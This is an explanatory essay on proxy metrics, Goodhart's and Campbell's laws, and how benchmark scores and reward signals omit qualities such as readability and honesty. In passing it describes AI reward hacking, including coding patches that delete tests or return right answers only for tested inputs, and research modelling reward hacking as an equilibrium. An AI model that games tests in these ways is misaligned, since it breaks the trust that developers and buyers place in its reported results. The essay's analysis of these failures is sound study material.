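# Proxy metrics in AI evaluation and management: what measurement leaves out and what follows

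## What a proxy metric is

A proxy metric is a number that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Examination grades stand in for learning, and the share of crimes a police force solves stands in for good policing. In artificial intelligence (AI), the share of automated tests that a piece of code passes stands in for the quality of the code. AI developers use such numbers both to judge their systems and to build them, adjusting a system until some number rises. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) says that optimising metrics is central to most current approaches to AI. A badly chosen number can therefore mislead the people who read it and shape the system it describes.

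### From a goal to a decision

Suppose a software company is thinking of buying an AI coding assistant to fix bugs. A metric's goal is whatever the people using it want to know or bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the goal is an assistant whose fixes work and whose code the company's engineers can maintain for years. Nothing measures that directly, so the company decides to count a patch (a proposed change to the code) as good if the project's tests pass once the patch is in place. It collects 400 old bugs, asks the assistant for a patch for each, and has a program run the tests and record a pass or a fail. If 260 patches pass, the score is 65%, and the company buys the assistant if it decided beforehand to buy anything that scored 60% or more.

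The 400 bugs and the scoring rule make up a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. The program that runs the tests is an automated grader. The company could have chosen expert review instead, in which a qualified engineer reads the whole patch and accepts or rejects it. Engineers do reject patches that pass every test, perhaps because nobody else could follow the code, or because it opens a security hole that no test covers. Readability and security are omitted qualities here because they matter to the goal but don't affect the score.

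It is true that 65% of the patches passed these tests, but the figure could mislead the company if read to mean that the assistant writes good patches 65% of the time. That reading depends on the tests' construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or property that its users say it measures.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the same situation in symbols. Each possible state of a system, s, has a true value to the decision-maker, G(s), and a measured value, M(s). The decision-maker does not know enough to act on G, so accepts any state for which M(s) ≥ c, where c is a threshold. In the example, s is an assistant, M(s) is its pass rate and c is 60%. The paper calls any rule that assigns numbers to states a measure, and a measure becomes a metric when somebody uses it to make decisions.

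### Describing, comparing and rewarding

If the company only wants to describe what the assistant did on 400 bugs, the pass rate works well enough, provided that readers remember what it omits. Comparing assistants is harder because they may also differ in the omitted qualities. If one assistant passes 65% and another 60%, the second may well be the better buy if it writes much cleaner code.

Using a metric to give rewards is more demanding still. Once the vendor earns a bonus for every point on the pass rate, the pass rate is a target, meaning a metric that people or models have to reach or benefit from raising. When a developer trains a model on test results, the target is a reward signal, the number that training adjusts the model to increase. Managers can also set targets for their own staff. A company that wants its engineers to use AI productively might count the tokens each of them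 consumes. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that vendors bill for. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, drew much the same distinctions in 2007 between systems that supply background information about performance, systems that rank organisations against each other and systems that set targets.

A number can work as a description but fail as a reward, because rewarding it can change how people or models raise it. A passing test is decent evidence that an ordinary patch works, since the usual way to make a failing test pass is to fix the bug. But a patch can also return the right answers only for the inputs the test uses, or it can delete the test. Few engineers would bother with either if nobody counted passes. When passes bring in money or raise a reward signal, such tricks become worth finding, and the patches that pass are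 no longer the kind that gave the company confidence in the tests. Raising a metric by means that do not serve the goal is usually called gaming.

A proxy metric can fail even when nobody is trying to game it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a classroom in which the pupils who sit near the front get better grades. A visitor could use the seating to guess who is doing well. But if the teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front row, the pattern will probably disappear, because the seats did not cause the better grades.

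The social psychologist Donald Campbell collected cases from many fields in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In one, from studies of Soviet industry, the monetary value of a factory's output had usefully summarized its productivity. When planners made it the official goal, factories tooled up for a single product and kept making it, because retooling interrupted production. When planners measured output by weight instead, factories made their heaviest items, and when they counted items, factories made the easiest ones.

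### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem came from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money had a predictable relationship to incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the results, which came out in 1970, suggested it did, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader total, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used the findings to argue for abolishing direct controls on bank credit, since a stable relationship would let it rely on interest rates alone.

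The new regime began in 1971, and within two years £M3 was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing what they borrowed. The equation for M1 continued to work. Between 1972 and 1974, similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries, and the one that failed worst was almost always the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

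Other explanations account for part of this. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway. Central banks had also tended to choose the total that had looked steadiest until then, and some of that steadiness was presumably luck. But if luck were the only cause, the chosen total should later have done about as badly as the others, not worse.

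At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart stated the observation as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, published the paper in 1976 and identifies it as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". The memoir describes the law as "a jocular footnote", and according to the encyclopedia entry, it rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that the regularities are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were gathered.

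Campbell had reached a similar conclusion through his work on social programmes, probably earlier. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, and Dartmouth College issued it in December 1976. Some writers give the later date of the journal version, Campbell (1979). Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the social processes it is meant to monitor.

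Campbell counted these as two laws, and his police example shows why. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which corrupts the indicator. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This corrupts justice. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, and he admitted his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

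The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who a year earlier had given Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits the wording to her and notes that she was discussing examinations. She argued that the more an upper-second-class result is expected, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Many later writers attribute her words to Goodhart, as *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* does.

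The three claims differ. Goodhart's is about a relationship between quantities, and the essay *Goodhart as epistemologist* notes that the popular version slips from "statistical regularity" to "measure". The slip matters because a measure can stay accurate after the regularity has gone. For example, a pass rate can still be an exact count of passes when passing is no longer evidence of good code. Goodhart's story also involves no cheating, since the banks wanted deposits and had no stake in how fast £M3 grew. Campbell was writing about people who do have a stake in the figure, and only he added that the work itself gets worse. In a later encyclopedia entry, Goodhart moved somewhat closer to Campbell, observing that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and so may overlook manipulation.

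The claims also differ in strength. Campbell's is a matter of degree, and Goodhart's 1975 version includes the words "tend to", which his 1997 paraphrase drops. Strathern's sentence is unqualified and, taken literally, too strong. A measure can lose only some of its value when it becomes a target, so the 1975 wording is the safer guide.

### Why organisations use proxies

People have good reasons to count, and none of these authors concluded that they should stop. One reason is cost. If an engineer needs half an hour to review a patch, the 400 patches in the example take 200 hours, and the company must pay for that time again whenever the vendor releases a new version. An automated grader can do the job overnight. Speed also matters because feedback has to arrive while people can still act on it. Manheim suggests that end-of-year bonuses may motivate less well because they come so late. Training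 a model on test results would hardly be possible if a person had to mark every attempt.

Numbers also let people who have never met compare results. Two reviewers may apply different standards to two assistants, but a fixed set of tests applies the same standard to both, even if that standard is too narrow. *Goodhart as epistemologist* argues that as a system gets larger, people who refuse to use numbers become less and less able to tell whether things are going well overall.

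A rule that the company fixes in advance also limits favouritism, since it makes it harder for a manager to buy from a friend. Campbell was pessimistic about indicators, but he wanted agencies to admit people to social programmes by a strict numerical score, and thought the gain in fairness would more than outweigh the drawbacks. He noted that administrators resisted because they liked being free to make exceptions to their own rules. The protection is only partial, because, as Manheim points out, managers who can choose when to apply a metric can use it to disguise decisions they have made on other grounds.

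A proxy may also replace a worse measure. Early in the Vietnam War, the American and South Vietnamese militaries released estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could verify and that Campbell considered unbelievably large. The body count was a deliberately cautious substitute that included only the dead whom the enemy left on the battlefield. It described casualties better than the estimates had, but commanders then used it to evaluate individual battalions, which created "a new military goal, that of having bodies to count".

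Some proxies have a weaker justification. Manheim observes that organisations often measure whatever is convenient when they have not worked out what they want. For example, counting lines of code is easier than judging how well the code performs.

### Omission and optimisation

Discussions of Goodhart's law often run together two problems that can occur separately. The first is that a metric omits evidence about the goal, which can happen without incentives or bad faith. Even if the coding assistant's developer has never heard of the company's 400 bugs and nobody's pay depends on the result, the 65% score doesn't measure readability, so the company may still buy the wrong assistant. Picking the top scorer from a long list adds to the error because, as Manheim and Garrabrant show, selection on an inexact metric favours candidates whose scores overstate their worth.

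The second problem arises when people or models work to raise the number, because what it omits can then change how they act. In one of Campbell's cases, an employment office's count of the people it placed in jobs omitted how hard each person was to place. When such a count is used only to describe offices, the omission makes them hard to compare. But when managers rated staff by the count, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

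Manheim likewise treats metric design as two tasks, bringing the metric closer to the goal and preventing people from exploiting the remaining gap. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. If the company keeps its 400 bugs secret, the vendor cannot tailor the assistant to them, but the pass rate is no better a measure of readability. Adding a readability score would describe the assistant more fully, but paying the vendor according to that score would give the vendor a second number to game.

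## What is lost when a metric is chosen

An evaluation loses evidence about the goal at several points before anyone tries to raise the score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into components that include the capability of interest, the task, the inputs, the criteria for a good response, the metric and the analysis of results. Each component involves choices that readers cannot infer from the final score.

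### How evidence drops out

The losses begin with the definition of the goal. In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recalls meeting researchers who were building AI to make "good art", which they defined using Netflix data on hours of engagement. Art can move people or teach them, but viewing hours may reflect little more than how addictive a programme is. When Nguyen objected, the researchers offered to use any large dataset with a better definition, but Nguyen doubts that one will ever exist. The essay also describes algorithms for predicting "student success", a target that administrators set and defined by measures such as graduation and drop-out rates, which leave out students' mental health. Developers of a health-care algorithm likewise used patients' costs to represent their needs. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators sometimes confuse a criterion with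 the metric they use for it, and then can no longer ask whether the metric is suitable.

Evaluators can also test only some cases. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics they considered economically relevant. A model's knowledge of other topics has no effect on its score. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the AI benchmarking firm where they work, removed questions that had become too easy to be informative. Most models' scores fell, although the models had not got worse, as the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* points out. Studies of how much AI speeds up work have a similar problem with the tasks they leave out.

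Someone then decides what to record for each case. Artificial Analysis runs one test in which AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) complete business workflows, and the grade depends on the final state of the databases. Two agents that leave identical databases get the same grade, even if one opened confidential files it had no need to read. In another of the firm's tests, agents earn credit only for objectives they complete without breaking set rules, so the graders need a record of what the agents did along the way.

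Categories also limit what data records. Nguyen takes an example from *Sorting Things Out*, a history of classification by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use for mortality statistics, had separate categories for falls from beds, chairs, wheelchairs and commodes. For falls in the natural world, it had only "fall from a cliff" and "other fall". Once a clerk enters "other fall", nobody can use the statistics to count falls from haystacks, and no model can learn about them from those records.

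Scoring rules discard information that evaluators have already collected. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria written by experts, and a response counts toward the headline score only if it meets every criterion for its task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the test with 33.2% in figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September. The other two-thirds of its responses may have been nearly right or useless, since a response that misses one criterion scores the same as one that misses them all. The rule suits a client who can't use a document with any error in it, but an editor who expects to correct drafts learns very little from the score.

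Averaging can hide a large change in a single test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test because it more often left key facts out of its answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows a drop of only 3 points in the firm's combined index for coding agents. The choice of tests matters as much as the averaging. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relays early results in which Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index. Days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead on a revised version of that index.

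Every metric also covers a period, which its users may not have chosen deliberately. The software company in the earlier example runs its tests on the day a patch goes in. If the patch makes next year's upgrade harder, the company will already have counted it as a pass. Published scores are also tied to a date. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI kept changing Astra's figures after its launch, so two buyers could have compared the same products using different numbers.

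### Many situations, one number

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 scans, of which 900 show a common type of case and 100 a rare type.

| | Common cases right (of 900) | Rare cases right (of 100) | All cases right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Model B | 855 (95%) | 45 (45%) | 900 (90%) |

Both models score 90%, but model A misreads 10 of the rare cases and model B misreads 55. No analysis of the score alone can reveal this difference, because both sets of results produce the same score.

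Suppose a test has 900 common cases and 100 rare ones. If p is a model's accuracy on the common cases and q its accuracy on the rare ones, its overall score is 0.9p + 0.1q, and many combinations of p and q give 90%. The model could get every common case right and every rare case wrong, or every rare case right and 800 of the common ones. Counting the possibilities in between, 101 different pairs of totals give exactly 90%. Because the rare cases have less weight in the average, a score of 90% is compatible with any accuracy on them from 0 to 100%, but it requires an accuracy of at least about 89% on the common cases.

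The tie also depends on the mix of cases. At a clinic where half the scans are of the rare type, model A would still get 90% right, but model B would get only 70%. At a clinic where the rare type makes up 2% of scans, model B would do better than model A, getting 94% right.

The hospital can undo this loss if it has kept each scan's result and case type, since it can then report each type separately. It can't if nobody recorded the type, and if the sample contained no rare cases, it has no results to report for them. Losses from averaging and scoring can often be reversed while the raw results survive, but fixing losses from sampling and recording usually requires collecting new data.

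### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can output a guess or "I don't know." Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so a confident false answer and "I don't know" both score zero. The two responses have very different consequences for users, who may act on a false answer but can look elsewhere after reading "I don't know."

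Artificial Analysis therefore publishes two further figures for AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate", in effect a guess rate, is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it failed to answer correctly. The net score is the percentage of answers that were right minus the percentage that were wrong.

The table below uses results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026). Opus is an Anthropic model, and the two Gemini models are Google's. The post gives the guess rates, the net scores and enough information to calculate the Gemini models' accuracy. The remaining entries are calculated from these figures. For Opus, if a is the percentage right, then a − 0.5(100 − a) = 48, so a is about 65.

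| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partial or no answer (%) | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4–5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Opus comes first on accuracy, Carbon on net score and Argon on guess rate. Opus and Argon are two points apart on net score, but Opus gives about eight times as many wrong answers. This difference doesn't appear in the net score because Opus's extra correct answers offset its extra errors.

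In the November results, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But at maximum effort, the setting at which the model reasons longest before answering, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Somebody choosing a model by accuracy alone would see that Astra answers many questions correctly, but not how often it guesses on the rest.

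The guess rate has gaps too, since it doesn't measure how often a model is right. Fable 5.2 leads the test with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. That is a smaller share than Opus, even though Fable guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. A model that refused every question would have a perfect guess rate of zero. The rate also depends on settings, with Carbon's at 11% on high effort and 4% on medium.

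Artificial Analysis then combines these figures into its general index. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* explains that version 5 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and the share of failures on which a model does not guess has a weight of 5%. One point of accuracy therefore counts as much as a two-point reduction in guess rate. If Opus cut its guess rate from 50% to 4% and nothing else changed, its index score would rise by 2.3 points, the same increase it would get from a 23-point gain in accuracy.

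Sociologists call this step commensuration, which means comparing different things by a common metric. It helps buyers, who can't easily weigh nine tests at once. But it also requires deciding how much knowledge should count against caution, and a novelist and a pharmacist might reasonably disagree about that. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's point that a single ranking requires many such compromises and tends to conceal them.

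### What happens to evidence outside the metric

Institutions tend not to keep a record of what a metric omits, though in principle they could. Nguyen's essay explains this tendency by drawing on *Trust in Numbers* by the historian Theodore Porter. Porter describes information as communication between strangers, who have no shared understanding to rely on. To be useful to them, data has to make sense without its context. When Nguyen marks an essay, the written comments can reflect what the student was attempting and what the two discussed in class. The letter grade omits all that, which is why a distant administrator can average it with thousands of others.

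Porter's book takes an older example from Witold Kula's history of land measurement. A "hide" was the amount of land that would support an average family. To assess one, a person had to know the soil, the fish and the deer, and how they might fare in a drought. A farmer learns much less about what land can provide from its size in acres, but any official can measure it. As Nguyen recounts it, societies tended to move from hides to acres when large central bureaucracies replaced local government. Nguyen calls the new unit mechanically objective, which is different from being accurate. It means that anyone with the right training could repeat the procedure and get about the same result.

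Officials also have a defensive reason to prefer numbers. Porter wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." A manager who rejects a supplier because its product scored 58% when the threshold was 60% may face fewer complaints than one who relies on an engineer's opinion, although somebody had to choose the threshold.

Once decisions depend on a number, institutions stop routinely using evidence that the number leaves out. Staff at Nguyen's university can add notes beside each grade in a database, but the system cannot aggregate notes, and little of what staff write there reaches the people who make high-level decisions. Metrics can also determine funding. According to work by the sociologist Jennifer Lena that Nguyen cites, members of Congress who worried about favouritism in American arts funding imposed a system that replaced expert judgement with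 ticket sales.

A metric can even penalise an organisation for collecting the information the metric leaves out. Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, for years based its ratings heavily on the share of donations that charities spent on programmes rather than overheads. A charity that handed out water purifiers improved its rating by buying more of them, but if it built a database to find out whether people were still using them, the cost counted as overhead and its rating fell.

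Public debate can narrow in the same way. Merry reported that international discussion of sex trafficking had come to centre on an American government measure based on convictions. Poverty is closely related to trafficking, so a country that reduced poverty might well have less trafficking and fewer traffickers to convict, but fewer convictions would count as failure under the measure. The World Bank advises officials to collect qualitative evidence alongside the numbers and to preserve room for judgement.

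In the early 1970s, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described the process in four steps. People measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest, presume that the rest is unimportant, and finally say that it "really doesn't exist". This is now widely known as the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. The passage circulates in two versions. Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* cites a 1971 article in *Sales Management*, while Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* cites a 1972 work called "Corporate Priorities". In the 1972 wording, measuring what is easy is "OK as far as it goes", and the trouble starts when people disregard what they can't easily measure or give it an arbitrary value.

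The software company could go through these steps without anyone making an obviously foolish decision. It measures pass rates because it can, and the engineer who runs the trial leaves readability out of the report because there is no figure for it. The next year's buyers see a table with no column for readability and assume it made no difference. After a few changes of staff, nobody remembers that readability was a concern.

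It is unclear how often organisations completely discard the evidence a metric leaves out, because most of what we know comes from cases that scholars picked as instructive. *The Sociology of Quantification* (2018), a review of eight books, found that the field was still far from having general claims or a common theory, and that the closest thing to a common theory was probably that everyone cited Porter. Evaluators also sometimes restore a quality that earlier measures left out. Jackson and colleagues created AA-Omniscience because existing tests mostly measured general capabilities rather than whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs now gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it satisfies every other criterion. In both cases, evaluators could check the restored quality at scale, against known answers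 or source documents. These examples fit a narrower claim, that the evidence most likely to be lost permanently is the kind that remains hard to collect.

Nguyen doesn't want institutions to give up data, and acknowledges that relying on local experts can allow corruption. A response in the same journal, *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, agrees with most of the argument but adds that some sorting of people into categories is necessary.

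### When the loss does no harm

According to Nguyen, the first principle of data is that collecting it trades context and nuance for portability. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that this holds only for data aggregated from many people in many contexts. Data about a specific person in a specific context can keep its nuance. His objection is fair, but benchmarks aggregate by design, so the principle still applies to them. Any summary that assigns the same number to two different situations discards whatever distinguished them. This loss is unavoidable, but it may not affect what people do with the number.

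In statistics, a summary is sufficient for an unknown quantity if it keeps everything the data can reveal about that quantity, even though it discards other details. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times, gets 63 heads and reports only the total, leaving out the order. If the tosses are independent and each has the same chance θ of landing heads, every sequence with 63 heads has the same probability, θ⁶³(1 − θ)³⁷. The order therefore provides no further information about θ, and the total is sufficient. If the coin wears down so that heads become more common, the order matters and the total is no longer sufficient.

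A metric used to make a decision can leave out information about the goal, as long as it leads people to the choice they would have made with the full data. It is sufficient for that decision if no two situations with the same score call for different actions.

The hospital's 90% passes this test only if the hospital expects the same mix of cases as in the trial, regards all errors as equally serious, and has to use one model for everything. Models A and B are then equally good for its purposes, and the separate results would not affect its choice. If missing a rare case is worse than missing a common one, model A is the better choice. If staff can tell the two types apart beforehand, they can send the common cases to model B and the rare ones to model A, and expect 945 correct readings instead of 900, an option the average does not show.

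A wide margin makes a score more likely to be sufficient. If a third model reads 99% of the 1,000 scans correctly, it makes only ten errors, so it must get at least 90 of the 100 rare cases right. A model that scores 90% could misread all 100. This guarantee weakens as the group gets smaller. With only ten rare cases, a model could score 99% and still misread all of them.

Omitting evidence also matters less when that evidence correlates closely with what the metric includes. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its AA-Omniscience questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. Someone comparing those models overall would have lost almost nothing by using only the public questions. Accuracy and guess rate have no such relationship among the three models in the table above, so neither can substitute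 for the other.

It also helps if users broadly agree on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to a user, a partial answer or none is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −c. Ranking models by accuracy assumes that c is 0, and ranking them by net score assumes that it is 1. On the October figures, Opus is the best of the three models if c is below about 0.6, Carbon is best from there up to about 4, and Argon is best beyond that. The net score therefore leads to the right choice for a wide range of users, including many for whom c is not exactly 1. It would mislead a pub quiz writer who checks every answer anyway, and a lawyer for whom one invented precedent outweighs ten useful ones.

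All these conditions are easiest to meet when the people who design a metric know the decision it will serve. A company that builds a test for its own purchase can match the mix of cases to its own work and use its own costs. A public leaderboard serves thousands of buyers whose work and costs differ, and its designers can't make one number sufficient for all of them. Such a number is useful because of the portability that Nguyen describes, but each new group of users may need details that the metric discarded.

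Even a harmful loss can be worth accepting. Some people are unfit to drive with less than 0.08% alcohol in their blood, and others can drive safely with more, so a fixed limit gets some cases wrong. Nguyen notes that the limit remains in use because anyone with a breathalyser can apply it and get about the same result, while nobody has found a way to judge impairment itself that is as easy to repeat at scale. The voting age is a similar compromise, since no official could assess every citizen's maturity.

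Users of a metric can rarely tell from the metric alone whether it is sufficient. If all the patches that pass the software company's tests are about equally readable, the company can safely ignore readability when choosing between assistants. But pass rates can't show whether the patches are equally readable, so an engineer has to read some of them.

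## What optimisation does to the qualities a metric omits

The harm that optimising a metric does to the qualities it omits depends on whether those qualities compete with the measured ones for the same time or money, and on how far the optimisation goes.

### Ten hours of work

Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week to divide between fixing bugs, which the company counts, and documenting code, which it doesn't. If the engineer spends *a* hours on bugs and *b* hours on documentation, the work is worth √*a* + √*b* to the company, but the company's metric is √*a* alone. The square roots mean that each further hour on a task adds less than the one before.

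| Hours on bugs (a) | Hours on documentation (b) | Metric (√a) | Value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The engineer starts with two hours on bugs, which is too few. Moving time from documentation to bugs raises both the metric and the value until the hours are even, when an extra hour would be worth the same on either task. After that, the metric keeps rising while the value falls. Past eight hours on bugs, the company is worse off than it was at the start. The last hour does the most harm, since moving it from documentation to bugs adds 0.16 to the metric and lowers the value by 0.84.

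A manager who watches only the metric sees it improve steadily from 1.41 to 3.16. Checking the metric against the goal at the beginning wouldn't help much, because the two rise together between two and five hours.

Giving documentation too little weight would reduce the value much less here than leaving it out. If the metric were 2√a + √b, which gives bugs twice their proper weight, the engineer would maximise it by spending eight hours on bugs. The value would then be 4.24, about 5% below the best possible, compared with 29% below when the metric omits documentation.

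The damage can also depend on how capable the optimiser is. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes experiments with nine faulty proxies in four environments, including traffic control. Some proxies gave the right qualities the wrong weights, while others measured a concept by the wrong quantities or covered only part of the domain. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. With some proxies, the true reward dropped sharply once the models passed a certain capacity, so the drop could not be predicted from how well the proxy had worked for weaker models.

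### Rewarding one task among several

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), a management article first published in 1975 and later updated, is the informal forerunner of the economic theory. Kerr's cases include universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for publications, which are easier to count. In another case, an insurance company counted returned cheques and letters of complaint to try to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones usually didn't, and new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames such results partly on managers' fascination with objective criteria and partly on some parts of a job being much more visible than others.

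Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve contradictory goals, and that rewards that look inconsistent can be a sensible way to do it. The insurer's case partly supports them. Staff could have written to the physician to find out which operation the patient had, but the company also wanted them to pay claims within two days. Even so, nobody at the company seems to have decided how much overpayment the extra speed was worth.

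*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a way to work out how strong a reward should be, which Kerr's article does not. In its model, an employer hires a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Effort burdens the worker and benefits the employer, who can't observe it directly and sees only noisy measures of performance, perhaps for only some of the tasks. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at some rate for measured performance, knowing that the worker will divide their effort however suits them best.

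In older models with a single task, the employer had to balance motivation against risk, since a worker whose pay depends on a noisy measure can lose money through bad luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's newer model, the worker has several tasks, so a bonus also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Their main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but capture little of pupils' curiosity or creative thinking, and a teacher who spends more of the day on basic skills has less time to develop these other qualities.

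For two tasks of which the employer can measure only one, and can measure that one exactly, the best bonus rate is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂(C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. The worker gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort, so the best bonus is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If an extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of work that is twice as valuable per hour, the best bonus is zero. The bonus shrinks further if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

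The formula also covers tasks that make each other easier. When teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify. Anyone arguing against rewarding test scores therefore has to show that the two kinds of teaching compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why so many contracts contain no bonus with the example of a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder cares only about total effort, and is willing to do a certain amount without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes the builder put all that effort into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer one task to the other and will divide the time as the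 owner asks. The fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

Similarly, if the company pays the engineer a fixed wage, it can ask for five hours on each task and get a value of 4.47. With a bonus for fixing bugs, the engineer spends all ten hours on bugs. The bonus might also persuade the engineer to work longer, but reaching 4.47 by fixing bugs alone would take 20 hours, and somebody has to bear the cost of the extra ten.

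This case for weak rewards relies on people doing useful work without a bonus. If the builder would stay at home unless paid by results, a fixed wage would buy no work. The case also relies on the employer having some other way to direct the work, such as asking. When both conditions hold, a strong reward for one measurable task can be worse than no reward. An employee who has to meet a quota of AI queries is in much the same position as the builder with a deadline.

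Holmstrom and Milgrom point to business patterns that fit the model. McDonald's and Burger King at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what remained, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profits, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. In the model, a franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, so strong rewards for current sales are safer. In the electronics industry, firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff where they found it hard to measure what each person sold. Because the firms chose these arrangements themselves, other differences between them could explain the patterns.

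In the model, an employer can also keep strong rewards by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another. Paying the first person by results then doesn't draw effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. That isn't always possible, because an employer can't assign the speed of a piece of work to one employee and its quality to another.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI models. They assume that a model behaves as though it weights each quality by a mix of its weight in the evaluation and its true importance to the developer. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the evaluation's share of this mix. A quality that the evaluation omits keeps a weight of only (1 − λ) times its true importance. If the engineer behaved this way with λ at one half, documentation would count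 for half as much as bugs, and the engineer would spend eight hours on bugs and two on documentation. As λ approaches 1, the time spent on documentation would approach zero.

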